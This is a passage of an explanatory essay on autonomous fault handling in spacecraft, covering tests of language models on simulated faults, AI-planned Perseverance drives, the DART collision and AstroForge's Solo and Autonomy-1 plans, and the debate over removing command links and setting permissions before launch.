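Another weakness of the test is that the most cautious option was never correct in any of the ten scenarios, so a model that was too reluctant to enter safe mode would have lost no points for it. This is why the cautious rule scored zero, which De Curtò and colleagues take as evidence that the models add value beyond a simple preference for safety. If each list had four options, a person who knew only to avoid the most cautious one and guessed among the rest would get five or more right 21 per cent of the time, but eight or more right only 0.3 per cent of the time. Guessing is therefore a poor explanation for Llama's score but a possible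 one for DeepSeek's.

The calls took 1.96 seconds on average. De Curtò and colleagues allow 2 seconds for a radiation-hardened onboard computer and conclude that the models could work within that limit. But the models ran on a cloud provider's servers, so the measurement is weak evidence of how fast they would run on a computer in space. Llama's 70 billion parameters would not fit in the memory of the CubeSat computer in Islam and Moraliyage's proposal.

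### What the autonomy score leaves out

The same study introduces an Autonomy Necessity Score, meant to show how far a mission has to act without Earth. With $\tau$ as the round-trip light time in seconds, the score is

$$\text{score} = \min\left(1, \frac{\log_{10}(\tau + 1)}{5}\right)$$

The logarithm compresses the range so that a satellite near Earth and a buoy on Titan fit on one scale. In their introduction, de Curtò and colleagues say they derived the score from the ratio of the delay to the time an event takes to become critical, but the formula contains only the delay.

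As a result, the score can't distinguish an emergency from a slow problem at the same distance. The table compares the score with the ratio of the delay to the time left before the damage is irreversible. The delays come from the study, and the times are illustrative. For the Titan buoy, the time is based on an assumed 20-watt-hour battery and a shortfall of 0.75 watts, or 10 per cent of the 7.5 watts its instruments use.

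| Situation | Round trip | Time until loss | Score | Round trip ÷ time until loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short circuit on a satellite near Earth | 1 s | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 10 |
| Mars landing | 840 s | 7 minutes | 0.585 | 2 |
| Titan buoy with a power shortfall | 9,521 s | 27 hours | 0.796 | 0.1 |
| Mars rover losing charge slowly | 840 s | 1 week | 0.585 | 0.001 |

A ratio above 1 means that people on Earth can't help in time even if they decide instantly. The Titan buoy has the highest score, but Mission Control would have a day to think about its battery. The satellite near Earth has the lowest score and the least time.

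The score also ignores gaps in contact. Islam and Moraliyage's CubeSat is out of reach for about 85 minutes of each 96-minute orbit. If that wait counted as delay, its score would rise from 0.06 to 0.74, the same as for the swarm near Jupiter. De Curtò and colleagues plan to extend the score to relay links whose delay depends on the satellites' orbits. The models received the critical time in their prompts, so leaving out the gaps affects the score more than the test of the models' answers.

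### A shifted weight on an underwater vehicle

A later study avoided several of these weaknesses by testing models on an uncrewed submarine, which, like a spacecraft, has to work without contact. *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* (Halba, Cooper and Bellingham, September 2026) described 480 simulated trials. Ordinary control software steered the vehicle and called a language model only when it detected abnormal behaviour. The prompt described the symptoms, the recent readings, the condition of the equipment and the available actions, and included reference material on eight areas of engineering. The model had to rank possible causes, decide whether to continue or abort, and write a new mission file. A program checked the file, and the simulator then ran it.

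The fault was a weight that had slipped forward, as a battery once did on a real vehicle of a related type. This pushes the nose down, and the elevator, a movable fin at the tail, has to push it back up. The fin's force grows roughly with the square of the vehicle's speed, so it can correct a larger shift when the vehicle moves faster. In the simulator, it could correct a shift of up to 24 millimetres at the cruising speed of 1.13 metres per second, and up to 40 millimetres during descent at 1.45 metres per second.

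Halba and colleagues simulated weight shifts of 5 and 50 millimetres during both descent and cruise. The vehicle could continue safely after the small shift, but after the large one it had to abort by dropping a weight and floating up. The team tested one frontier model, OpenAI's gpt-5.5, and three smaller ones that run on a single graphics card. They gave each model three prompts with different amounts of engineering guidance and repeated every condition ten times. They counted a diagnosis as correct if the model listed the shifted weight, or something physically equivalent, among its top three causes.

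| Model | Correct cause in top three | Correct cause ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 85–90% | 43–75% |
| nemotron-nano-12b-v2 | 60–78% | 20–30% |
| gemma4:12b | 30–42% | 8–13% |
| gpt-oss:20b | 10–28% | 0–5% |

The ranges cover the three versions of the prompt. The choice of model made far more difference than the amount of guidance, whose effect on the top-three results was too small to distinguish from chance. But gpt-5.5 ranked the correct cause first in only 43 per cent of trials with the least guidance, compared with 75 per cent with the most.

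The weaker models often diagnosed a broken elevator fin, although the readings showed it moving as commanded. The most successful small model, nemotron, worked through the areas of engineering one by one and kept several explanations open. The model gpt-oss did the most calculations, but often only after it had settled on the elevator as the cause, so they did not correct the mistake.

Good diagnosis did not reliably lead to good decisions. The next table shows how often each model correctly chose to continue or abort, compared with a rule that always aborts.

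| Shift and phase | Correct choice | gpt-5.5 | gpt-oss | nemotron | gemma4 | Always abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm, cruise | Continue | 93% | 53% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 mm, descent | Continue | 90% | 27% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 mm, cruise | Abort | 100% | 93% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 mm, descent | Abort | 33% | 80% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 79% | 63% | 48% | 50% | 50% |

Aborting was correct in half the trials, so a model couldn't score well by always aborting or never aborting. On average, gemma4 did no better than the rule that always aborts, because it also aborted every time, and nemotron did slightly worse. The model that scored best overall, gpt-5.5, made the most dangerous mistake more often than any other model. With the large shift during descent, it continued in 20 of 30 trials although the vehicle no longer had enough control. Descent partly hides this fault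 because the vehicle is supposed to point its nose down and get deeper.

In those 20 trials, the check on the mission file did not prevent the mistake, because it could confirm that a file was valid but left the model to judge whether the vehicle still had enough control. Halba and colleagues recommend that ordinary software calculate quantities such as how much force the elevator has left, and check critical decisions against them. In this case, it would have been enough to check whether the fin was at its limit and the nose was still dropping, and to abort if so, whatever the cause.

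A typical trial took about 45 seconds with gemma4 and about 250 with gpt-oss. A vehicle moving at 1.13 metres per second with its nose 30 degrees down descends about 25 metres in 45 seconds and 140 metres in 250. Halba and colleagues therefore suggest that the ordinary software put the vehicle in a safe state while the model works. A submarine can usually do this by floating up, and a coasting spacecraft by entering safe mode, but a lander has no equivalent.

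The study is the strongest evidence so far about language models and vehicle faults, but it covers only one type of fault. It also only partly tests how models handle an unforeseen fault. The ordinary software had no response for a shifted weight, but one of the eight sections of reference material explained the physics. An account of the real incidents was published in 2015, so the models may also have seen it in training.

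### Checking an answer before acting on it

Researchers at Caltech and JPL have tried giving a language model a role in which a separate test can catch its mistakes. *AI Space Cortex* (Touma, Daş and colleagues, 2025) describes their experimental control system for a lander on an icy moon such as Jupiter's Europa. Such a lander would run on batteries in strong radiation and might be able to contact Earth for only about 40 of every 85 hours. Its mission would be short, and every hour in safe mode would use up part of it.

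In one system, OpenAI's GPT-4o looks at pictures of the surface and ranks places to scoop up a sample. Hand-written filters first remove objects that the arm can't reach or pick up. The arm then presses a probe into the chosen spots and rejects any that are too hard. If the model mistakes solid rock for loose soil, the probe reveals the error before the scoop can get damaged. In one example, it took 8 minutes and 40 seconds to go from taking the picture to confirming a site.

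For faults in the arm's joints and sensors, Touma and colleagues use a different program, MONSID, which compares commands and readings with a model of the arm, much as Livingstone did on Deep Space 1. Responses such as trying again, using a backup sensor or recalibrating a damaged arm are also prepared in advance. A language model helps judge whether to start sampling, based on the battery, fault reports and surroundings. The team used GPT-4o over the internet, and lists limited power and the need to shrink the model as obstacles to running one on board.

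Fixes for software faults are easier to check than fixes for mechanical ones, because engineers can run a repaired program before sending it. *SatMend* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November with language-model agents, which can use tools and retry after a failure. The agents worked on the ground and repaired programs on simulated groups of 16 to 64 satellites. They decided whether a program needed new code or only a restart or corrected settings, tested each repair and sent it up during the next contact. Separate software on the satellite installed the repair and checked that the program worked again.

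The agents restored 192 of 224 faulty programs (86 per cent) within 600 seconds. The best existing repair method that Luo and colleagues compared them with restored 124. The result is promising where engineers have already defined what a working program should do. Passing a test is weaker evidence that a program has no faults that depend on timing, such as the deadlock in Remote Agent.

A stuck valve or a damaged solar panel is harder to handle this way, because nobody on Earth can test the repair on the broken part. Di, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era*, built a laboratory copy of a spacecraft's power system and introduced 17 types of fault. When their language model, trained on past cases, identified a fault type, it was right more than 90 per cent of the time. They designed the system to assist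 people on the ground, and they rule out full autonomy because space missions demand high reliability and human control. The result covers only the types of fault the model had learned, so it doesn't show how the model would handle a new one.

Islam and Moraliyage would give their onboard model more freedom. When a new fault occurs, the model works out a repair, applies it and stores it. If a later fault is similar enough, the satellite applies the stored repair without consulting the model. Commands from the ground would go through a separate safety check, but the published procedure for onboard repairs has no such check and no step to confirm that a repair worked before storing it. The satellite could therefore keep repeating a wrong remedy, as Mars Global Surveyor did with its hot battery.

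### The AI-planned drives on Mars

Language models have already helped plan a spacecraft's movements on another planet, although not in an emergency. On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres on Mars along routes planned with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) calls these the first AI-planned drives on another world. The routes were planned on Earth, and the rover followed them using its existing software, which steers around obstacles between waypoints.

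Human planners normally choose the waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. For these drives, Claude examined orbital images and terrain slope data, identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and laid out a path. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that it built the route from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its own work. Claude also wrote the commands in the rover's command language, using data and experience that JPL's engineers had collected over years of driving.

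The engineers then ran the commands through a simulation of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. They also reviewed the route themselves and made small changes. The drivers adjusted it at one narrow passage, where pictures taken from the ground showed sand ripples on both sides more clearly than the pictures from orbit. Claude had not seen the ground pictures. An earlier rover, Spirit, got stuck in sand in 2009 and never drove again.

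The engineers estimate that this method will halve the time they spend planning routes. The drives show that a language model can produce a usable plan for real terrain if people prepare the information and check the result. Nothing went wrong during the drives and people had time to review the plans, so we can't tell from them how the model would respond to a fault.

### How much stronger models would change

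Language models have shown weak results in planning as well as diagnosis. *AstroReason-Bench Exposes LLM Gaps in Space Planning* (Voss, 2026) describes a January 2026 benchmark on tasks such as scheduling ground stations and satellite observations. Language-model agents did substantially worse than specialised planning programs. They lost track of constraints in long plans, struggled with the number of possible combinations and departed from the laws of orbital motion. An emergency plan for a spacecraft could require all three skills. In *AI-planned rover route sheds light on the future of space exploration* (Rose, 2026), Sanjay Joshi, an engineer at the University of California, Davis, argues more generally that autonomy alone does not guarantee safety, and that computers have trouble matching the problem-solving skills and intuition that people build up over time.

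Optimists expect the abilities Claude showed in planning the drives to carry over to harder missions. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest, argues that understanding new situations quickly and writing code for complex instruments would be useful on probes so distant that radio signals take hours to arrive. Matt Wallace, manager of JPL's Exploration Systems Office, imagines AI systems on board rovers and helicopters, trained with the knowledge of NASA's engineers, scientists and astronauts.

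The evidence on both sides is somewhat out of date because the models in the fault and planning tests are weaker than the best ones of late 2026. The strongest named model in the fault tests was gpt-5.5. Halba and colleagues found that the choice of model affected diagnosis more than anything else they varied, so a newer one may well do better. The results of 80 per cent on ten questions and 33 per cent in one phase of a simulated dive therefore don't establish the limit of what language models can do.

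A stronger model would not remove every obstacle. It can't use a reading that the spacecraft never took, or account for the drawbacks of a clock correction if nobody has supplied them. The strongest models also run in large data centres. A spacecraft that has to respond before Earth can answer needs a model that fits its own memory and power supply, and in Halba and colleagues' trials the small models were much worse at diagnosis than the frontier one.

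Wang proposes that onboard software handle frequent, well-understood faults and that people on Earth handle complex or ambiguous ones. This fits the evidence, but unforeseen failures are likely to be ambiguous, and the proposal doesn't cover those that can't wait for people on Earth.

When there is time to consult Earth, a strong model there could help sooner than one on board. A model that can search years of records in minutes might help people diagnose a failure faster, though it cannot shorten the signal's round trip. It would still need data from the spacecraft, which Mars Global Surveyor could not send once its antenna pointed away from Earth.

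## DART and Autonomy-1: spacecraft meant to fly without commands from Earth

In 2005 NASA flew DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology), a spacecraft that could not receive commands, so engineers on Earth could not send it a repair even if they diagnosed a fault. DART was meant to find another satellite in Earth orbit and manoeuvre around it without help, but it ran into the satellite. (NASA later reused the name for a spacecraft that deliberately hit an asteroid in 2022.) The American company AstroForge plans a 2027 mission, Autonomy-1, that would also fly without commands and use a neural network to choose how to respond to anomalies.

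### How DART was meant to find its target

DART's target was MUBLCOM, an old military communications satellite. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* describes a 24-hour mission with 27 objectives. At a distance, DART calculated its position relative to MUBLCOM using GPS receivers on both spacecraft. Close up, a sensor that bounced laser light off reflectors on MUBLCOM was meant to take over. Between 500 and 200 metres, the sensor gave only the direction to the target. Within 200 metres, it could also measure the target's distance and orientation.

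The designers left out the means to receive commands because they thought this suited a demonstration of autonomy. Signal delay did not make this necessary, since a radio signal reaches a satellite in low orbit in a small fraction of a second.

DART launched on 15 April 2005. It met all its objectives for the first eight hours and arrived about 40 kilometres behind MUBLCOM and 7.5 kilometres below it.

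### An error that returned every three minutes

Like a lander's software, DART's software predicted the spacecraft's position and speed, then corrected the prediction by a fraction of the difference between it and the sensor readings, which came from GPS. Engineers call this fraction the gain. If the difference grew too large, the software reset itself, discarding its estimate and starting again from the main GPS receiver's readings.

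That receiver's speed reading was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second. Every reset put this error into the new estimate, so the predicted position drifted from the measured one until the difference triggered another reset. This happened about once every three minutes throughout the mission.

The gain determined whether the software could break out of the cycle. Suppose it makes one correction a second and never corrects the speed error $b$ itself. With a gain of $K$, the difference between the predicted and measured positions levels off at

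$$\frac{b \times 1\text{ s}}{K}$$

With a gain of 10 per cent, that is 6 metres. With a gain of 0.2 per cent, it is 300 metres, and if the software resets at 100 metres, it does so after about three minutes and 20 seconds. These gains and this limit are made up, and real software also corrects its speed, but the board that investigated the accident found the same kind of fault. DART's gain was so low that the calculation could not settle after the first reset. The board's tests showed that the original, higher gain would have ended the cycle of resets.

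Engineers had lowered the gain shortly before launch. They had corrected a missing unit conversion in a simulation, and the simulations then showed better results near the target with a lower gain. To keep the launch date, they did not test the change properly with the flight hardware and software.

The receiver's error was a known bug, but the team had never installed the fix. Most of the team believed the navigation software did not use the receiver's speed reading at all. A change to the reset logic had made the software use it, but the people testing the receiver did not know. The preflight simulations could not reveal the problem because the simulated receiver measured speed perfectly. The software was supposed to tolerate an error of 2 metres per second, more than three times the real one.

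### The missed waypoint and the collision

DART steered with frequent small thruster firings instead of a few planned burns. Each wrong position estimate led to more firings, and the spacecraft used far more of its nitrogen propellant than expected.

The laser sensor could have corrected DART's estimate of its distance to MUBLCOM. But the software would switch on the sensor's full set of measurements only after DART had passed through an imaginary sphere of radius 6.3 metres, 200 metres behind the target. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 metres. It therefore had to navigate accurately before it could use the measurements that would correct its navigation. A simpler rule, such as using the distance measurement as soon as the sensor produced a valid one, might have avoided this.

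After missing the sphere, DART still received increasingly accurate measurements of MUBLCOM's direction. It could point straight at the satellite but could not tell how far away it was.

The collision-avoidance software activated one minute and 23 seconds before impact. It took the spacecraft's position and speed from the same navigation data as the guidance software, so its estimate of the approach was wrong in the same way.

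| At the moment of collision | Navigation data | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to MUBLCOM | 130 metres | 0 |
| Motion relative to MUBLCOM | Moving away at 0.3 m/s | Approaching at 1.5 m/s |

If DART had been approaching at 1.5 metres per second throughout that time, it was about 125 metres away when collision avoidance activated. Stopping in that distance would take a deceleration of about 0.009 metres per second squared, roughly a thousandth of Earth's gravity. With a correct distance estimate, DART could probably have avoided the satellite. Runtime assurance has the same weakness when the guard and the controller share a wrong state estimate.

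Just under four minutes after the collision, DART's software calculated that the propellant was almost gone and began the preprogrammed departure, which went as planned. The software had overestimated how much propellant DART had used, and about 30 per cent remained. MUBLCOM's systems restarted after the impact and the satellite resumed operation. FlightGlobal reports that the impact changed its orbit by 5.5 to 9.5 kilometres.

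### What controllers saw

Controllers noticed a navigation problem before the final approach began. They then saw that DART was using too much propellant and realised that the mission would probably end early. They did not know at the time that DART had hit MUBLCOM.

Controllers had no way to intervene. It is hard to say how much a command link would have helped, since the collision came less than three hours after the successful first phase, and the board had to read the code carefully to explain the resets. But with a link, controllers could have ordered DART to stop approaching and leave without knowing what caused the resets. DART already had a working departure manoeuvre, and they only needed a way to start it early. The Remote Agent team had kept a way to intervene and used it to end the run in which their software deadlocked.

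### The causes the board found

| Area | Findings |
|---|---|
| Design | Collision avoidance used the same data as guidance; the waypoint was too small; the gain was too low; the navigation was too sensitive to wrong speeds |
| Testing | The simulated receiver had no speed error; nobody properly tested the late change to the gain; the failure analysis covered the complete loss of a navigation component but not one that worked badly |
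| Management | Schedule pressure; an inexperienced team that rejected expert advice; NASA oversight that did not extend to raw test data; a risk level that managers did not revise as the mission became more important |

Accepting a high risk made sense when DART began as an experiment with a proposed cost of $47 million. By the time it flew, it had cost $110 million and was NASA's first flight demonstration for its new programme to explore the Moon and Mars. Its software still followed a timed sequence of fixed commands, an approach that Orbital Sciences, the contractor, had carried over from its Pegasus rocket. The approach had worked for a launch lasting minutes, but the board found that it could not adapt to unexpected inputs in orbit.

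Press accounts of the board's briefing differ on who was responsible. SpaceNews attributed the errors to the design team led by Orbital, while *A Wealth of Errors Led to DART Spacecraft’s Failure, Chief Investigator Says* (2006) also blamed NASA's own team. The second account better fits the official summary, which also faults NASA's oversight. NASA headquarters accepted less blame than the board assigned it and disputed the finding that the type of contract was at fault.

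The summary does not list the missing command link as a root cause. The board's main technical recommendation for later rendezvous missions was a collision-avoidance sensor completely independent of the main navigation sensors.

### Odin, 2025

AstroForge, which wants to mine metals from asteroids, learned how much a mission can depend on its radio link when it lost Odin, its first deep-space craft. Odin launched on 26 February 2025 to photograph an asteroid that the company believed to be metallic. Snowden writes in *Odin't*, the company's own review, that AstroForge built the craft in under ten months for about $3.5 million and gave it a 30 per cent chance of success. According to The Space Review's *The new wave of asteroid mining ventures*, the chief executive, Matt Gialich, had told his staff that if they weren't scared at launch, the company had gone too slowly.

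Odin's battery would last about two and a half hours without the solar panels. Its radio amplifier was off by default. For the first hours after launch, the company depended on a single 5-metre dish in Australia. Gialich (2025) says in *Ground Communications* that wrong settings there prevented any communication for at least 45 minutes.

Other stations failed too. An amplifier at a dish in the Azores had burned out less than a day before launch. In India, a new mobile-phone tower interfered with one dish, and a test signal that nobody could switch off would have drowned out Odin's transmissions at another. A station in Kentucky lacked an amplifier it needed for weak signals.

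Amateur radio operators in Germany picked up a 13-second signal about seven hours into the flight and another about nine hours later. The first signal showed that Odin had started its computer and received some power from its solar panels, since the battery alone could not have lasted that long. Nobody has established why Odin fell silent. AstroForge's leading theory is that the panels did not open fully, and another is that the spacecraft was tumbling. Gialich concedes that the failures on the ground may have ended the mission.

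It is not certain that Odin obeyed a command. Snowden says its computer responded to commands and that the company established two-way contact. Gialich wrote more cautiously in the earlier *Earning the Learnings* that the team was sending a command to switch off the amplifier around the time of the second signal, but that a healthy spacecraft would have switched it off by itself.

Odin's experience is a reasonable argument for spacecraft that need less attention from Earth, because it was moving away so fast that controllers had only days to sort out problems. But several of the failures affected receiving signals as well as sending them, and a spacecraft that manages itself still needs a working antenna on Earth for anyone to use its data. AstroForge's first remedies were also conventional: a radio beacon that starts automatically, more thorough tests of ground stations, and at least two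 stations in view when the spacecraft separates from its rocket.

### Solo and the software underneath it

In September 2026, AstroForge announced a larger change, an onboard system called Solo. Wall's (2026) *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* reports that Solo combines conventional control software, models of the spacecraft's subsystems and a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models. The transformer learns which sensor readings are relevant to one another. Clubic's *Un vaisseau spatial piloté par une IA* says Solo monitors about 2,500 sensors, looks for anomalies and decides what to do next.

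Analyzing the sensor readings together could reveal problems that separate thresholds miss, such as sunlight overheating Mars Global Surveyor's battery. But a damaged spacecraft may produce data unlike what the transformer was trained on.

Solo works on top of ordinary flight software. Gialich's *Flight Software at AstroForge* describes the version for DeepSpace-2, AstroForge's next spacecraft. Two simple, radiation-hardened computers handle power, heating and the radios. They can restart the two faster computers that handle navigation, images and propulsion. AstroForge designed the electronics so that the spacecraft could lose any one computer, sensor, cable or reaction wheel and still finish its mission. If power runs low, the software switches off everything nonessential.

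If these measures can't handle a problem, the software tries to keep the spacecraft alive until operators can diagnose the problem and send a command. On Autonomy-1, Solo would also have to make the diagnosis and issue the command.

The data rate helps explain why AstroForge wants the diagnosis on board. At its maximum range of 20 million kilometres, DeepSpace-2 can send about 1,000 bits per second. If each of 2,500 readings takes 16 bits, sending one complete set takes

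$$\frac{2{,}500 \times 16}{1{,}000} = 40 \text{ seconds}$$

The signal takes another 67 seconds to reach Earth. An onboard program can compare the same readings many times while operators wait for one set.

### A shadow flight that has slipped

AstroForge plans to try Solo first in shadow mode on DeepSpace-2, a 200-kilogram spacecraft meant to visit a near-Earth asteroid. Engineers will stay in control while Solo only records its decisions.

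In June 2026 AstroForge had just assembled DeepSpace-2's main hardware and expected to launch the spacecraft before the end of the year, according to Gialich's *We Built the Spacecraft*. It was to travel with IM-3, a Moon lander from Intuitive Machines. But on 26 October, Foust's *Dodging bullets and firing blanks* (2026) reported that only one American robotic lander, Griffin-1, was still due to launch that year. DeepSpace-2 will therefore have to wait until at least 2027 unless AstroForge finds another rocket. In November, Intuitive Machines' chief executive said the company was still "laser focused" on IM-3, according to Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026).

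Autonomy-1 is also due in 2027. If that date holds, the delay will leave AstroForge less time than it planned to learn from the shadow flight, and Autonomy-1 could launch first.

In Orbit Aerospace plans a similar test of onboard software it is developing for the radio blackout during re-entry, when a capsule might overheat on one side without anyone on Earth knowing. The Vanguard USA's *In Orbit Aerospace pivots to onboard spacecraft autonomy* reports that the software should fly in shadow mode on a US Air Force and NASA mission in the first quarter of 2027.

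### What a shadow test can show

A shadow test exposes software to real sensor noise, real radiation and the quirks of a particular spacecraft, none of which a simulator reproduces perfectly. Engineers can see how often the software raises false alarms and whether it keeps up with the data. An absurd recommendation does no harm because the spacecraft doesn't act on it.

If DART's navigation software had first flown in shadow mode on another spacecraft, the repeated resets would probably have appeared in the records, because the receiver's speed error did not depend on what the thrusters did. But the missed waypoint would have been harder to find, because DART reached that point by following its own faulty steering.

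This limit applies to any program that monitors a spacecraft without controlling it. Suppose a reaction wheel slows down and Solo recommends switching it off, but the engineers leave it on and the wheel recovers. The flight data show that waiting worked, but not what would have happened if the engineers had switched the wheel off. A simulation can show that only if it models the wheel correctly, and DART's simulation wrongly modeled its receiver as perfect.

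Decisions about anomalies also have to be scored separately from routine ones. If Solo makes 100,000 decisions during a flight and only 60 of them concern anomalies, a program that always recommends doing nothing matches the engineers' decisions 99.94 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that Solo handles all 60 anomalies correctly. If its true error rate is $p$ and the anomalies are independent, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{60}$. The highest error rate that still gives a perfect record at least 5 per cent of the time follows from

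$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.05 \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%$$

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. After $n$ trials without an error, the upper limit on the error rate at 95 per cent confidence is about $3/n$, or 5 per cent for 60 trials.

| Anomalies handled without an error | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

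A single mistake among the 60 would raise the limit to 7.7 per cent. Even 4.9 per cent is high for a spacecraft that nobody can correct, because at that rate there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one mistake in the next 20 anomalies. A mistake may be harmless, but a perfect record doesn't show how serious the first one will be.

Few missions would supply 60 independent cases, and 60 alarms from one sticking wheel amount to little more than one case. The limit also applies only to the kinds of anomalies that occurred during the test, in the same proportions. If all 60 involved heaters, wheels and radio dropouts, the calculation gives no limit for a leaking propellant tank. The engineers may also disagree about the right response to an unforeseen failure, so there may be nothing to score Solo against.

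DeepSpace-2 is going into deep space, while Autonomy-1 is meant to stay in Earth orbit, where a spacecraft may pass in and out of the planet's shadow many times a day. Some of what Solo gets right near an asteroid will carry over to Earth orbit, but a good record near an asteroid isn't enough to show that it will work as well on Autonomy-1.

### Autonomy-1

Autonomy-1 is to launch on the first flight of Stoke Space's Nova rocket and operate COMPASS, a NASA instrument for studying the Sun. After separating from the rocket, the spacecraft will send data to Earth but receive no instructions.

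AstroForge says Autonomy-1 will be the first mission to complete all its work after separation without a command from the ground. DART also flew without commands but met or partly met only 11 of its 27 objectives, so the claim depends on the word "complete".

The plan for one-way data suggests that Autonomy-1 may have no receiver for commands, though AstroForge could also fit one and choose not to use it. The choice would make no difference if everything went well. But if Solo pointed the spacecraft the wrong way and its battery began to drain, people on Earth could try to help only if it had a receiver.

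### Should anyone remove the command link?

AstroForge's main argument for autonomy is cost. Clubic compares the company's plan with OSIRIS-REx, a NASA mission to the asteroid Bennu, for which about a hundred operators worked in eight-hour shifts. AstroForge argues that this approach becomes harder to sustain as the number of spacecraft grows, because it relies on limited communications, expensive ground stations and specialist teams. Ishaan Patel, chief technology officer of In Orbit, makes a similar point about satellites in Earth orbit.

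Antennas are scarce too. Gialich writes that NASA's Deep Space Network already has more missions than it can comfortably serve. For Odin, AstroForge arranged to use ten antennas in six countries through five companies, and its team sometimes had to compete for antenna time with other spacecraft from the same launch.

Some spacecraft must act on their own because people cannot help them in time. Signal delay is a strong reason for this during a landing on Mars but a weaker one near Earth. The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* describes a hypothetical American early-warning satellite with seconds to evade an approaching spacecraft, and attributes the need for autonomy partly to a massive signal delay. At the height of such a satellite, about 36,000 kilometres, a signal's round trip takes only a quarter of a second. The satellite may still have to act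 alone because people need more than a few seconds to understand the threat and decide what to do.

The earlier accidents also support leaving out the receiver, because a spacecraft without one can't be harmed by a faulty command sent after launch. A mistaken upload from Earth began the loss of Mars Global Surveyor, and New Horizons went into safe mode because of a flaw in its command sequence.

The objection to a spacecraft that accepts no commands from Earth is that nobody can correct it. If the designers gave the software a wrong goal, the spacecraft will keep pursuing it. If the software contains a fault, it must detect and repair that fault itself, even though the fault may be in the code that detects faults. DART's navigation software reset itself about 20 times an hour, but the resets did not fix the problem.

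Most arguments for autonomy support using the command link less often but don't require removing it. A spacecraft's receiver can stay on without a team of a hundred on duty. If operators checked the spacecraft only once a week, AstroForge would save most of the antenna time and could still intervene. The company could publish its transmission records to prove that nobody helped the spacecraft.

The value of a command link depends on the mission. If a link gives an extra 5 per cent chance of saving a spacecraft, it is worth $175,000 on a $3.5 million craft like Odin and $5.5 million on a mission like DART, counting only the cost of the craft. A company that flies many cheap spacecraft might reasonably accept some losses to avoid paying for operators. But this calculation leaves out damage to others, and DART hit a satellite that was still working.

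### Permissions set before launch

Eurasia Review proposes a compromise in which people decide before launch what the onboard software may do on its own. They would define where the spacecraft may go, which kinds of action it may take, which reserves of fuel or power it must not use, and which decisions need new approval. A rover that loses track of its position and finds it again could continue along its approved route, but could not enter an area whose hazards nobody had assessed.

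For each decision, the software would record the rule it applied, the sensor readings, the software version and the remaining resources. When contact returned, operators would compare this record with the spacecraft's condition and resolve any discrepancies before sending new commands that could have serious consequences.

Permissions can also be too tight. If a spacecraft has to ask Earth before photographing a short-lived event, the event will be over by the time the answer arrives. Under the proposal, designers would therefore approve some kinds of initiative in advance and limit the resources they may use.

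A list of permitted actions would not have been enough on DART. A rule against coming too close to MUBLCOM would have failed if it relied on the navigation data, which put the satellite 130 metres away at the moment of impact. The more useful part of the proposal is that permissions should narrow or expire when the facts that justified them no longer hold. For example, DART might have lost its permission to approach after three navigation resets in an hour. With a reset about every three minutes, it would have reached that limit in under ten minutes and could have begun its prepared departure. This rule is easy to write with hindsight, but repeated resets are a sign of trouble whatever their cause.

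Some of these protections would still work on Autonomy-1, where engineers could limit what Solo may do and check its records as they arrive. But operators could not send new approvals, so a decision that needed one could never go ahead. They also could not stop Solo from repeating a mistake they found in its records.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for their companies' activities in space and requires "authorization and continuing supervision". Eurasia Review points out that this does not require someone on Earth to steer a spacecraft all the time. It is less clear whether watching a spacecraft counts as supervision when nobody can intervene. Licensing authorities could ask a company to show before launch which decisions its software may take, how those permissions expire, and what record the spacecraft will send back.

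## Crews far from Mission Control, and the AI assistants tested to help them

Unlike Autonomy-1, a crew travelling to Mars could repair equipment by hand and take advice from Earth, though the advice might come too late. NASA's *Risk of Adverse Mission Outcomes Due to Earth Independent Human-Systems Operations* describes the danger that a crew without today's level of ground support will fail to deal with critical malfunctions that nobody anticipated. Buckland, Parisi and colleagues (2022), in *NASA'S Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture*, rate this risk five out of five for both likelihood and consequence on a long Mars mission.

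### What was new on Apollo 13

An oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 on 13 April 1970, more than 300,000 kilometres from Earth. The main ship, the command module, was losing oxygen and power, so the three astronauts moved into the attached lunar module. The lander was designed to support two people for about two days, but it had to support three for about four.

The rescue has a reputation as a feat of improvisation, but several parts of it had a history.

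| Part of the rescue | What existed before | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Living in the lunar module | Controllers had studied it as a lifeboat after a simulated failure in training a year earlier | Making its supplies last for three people |
| Steering with the lunar module's engine | Apollo 9 had fired the engine with both craft joined in 1969 | Relying on it to get home |
| Removing carbon dioxide | Both craft carried filters, but of different shapes | An adapter made from plastic bags, cardboard, hose and tape |
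| Restarting the cold command module | Normal checklists for each system | A new sequence that fitted the little battery power left |

People on the ground did most of the inventing, including the adapter and the restart sequence, neither of which was in any existing procedure. Engineers designed the adapter from things they knew the crew had on board, tested it and had the instructions read to the crew by radio. Controllers wrote the restart sequence in about three days, and astronauts on Earth tried it in a simulator. The crew worked with skill and good judgement, and had already thought of using the lunar module as a lifeboat when Mission Control suggested it.

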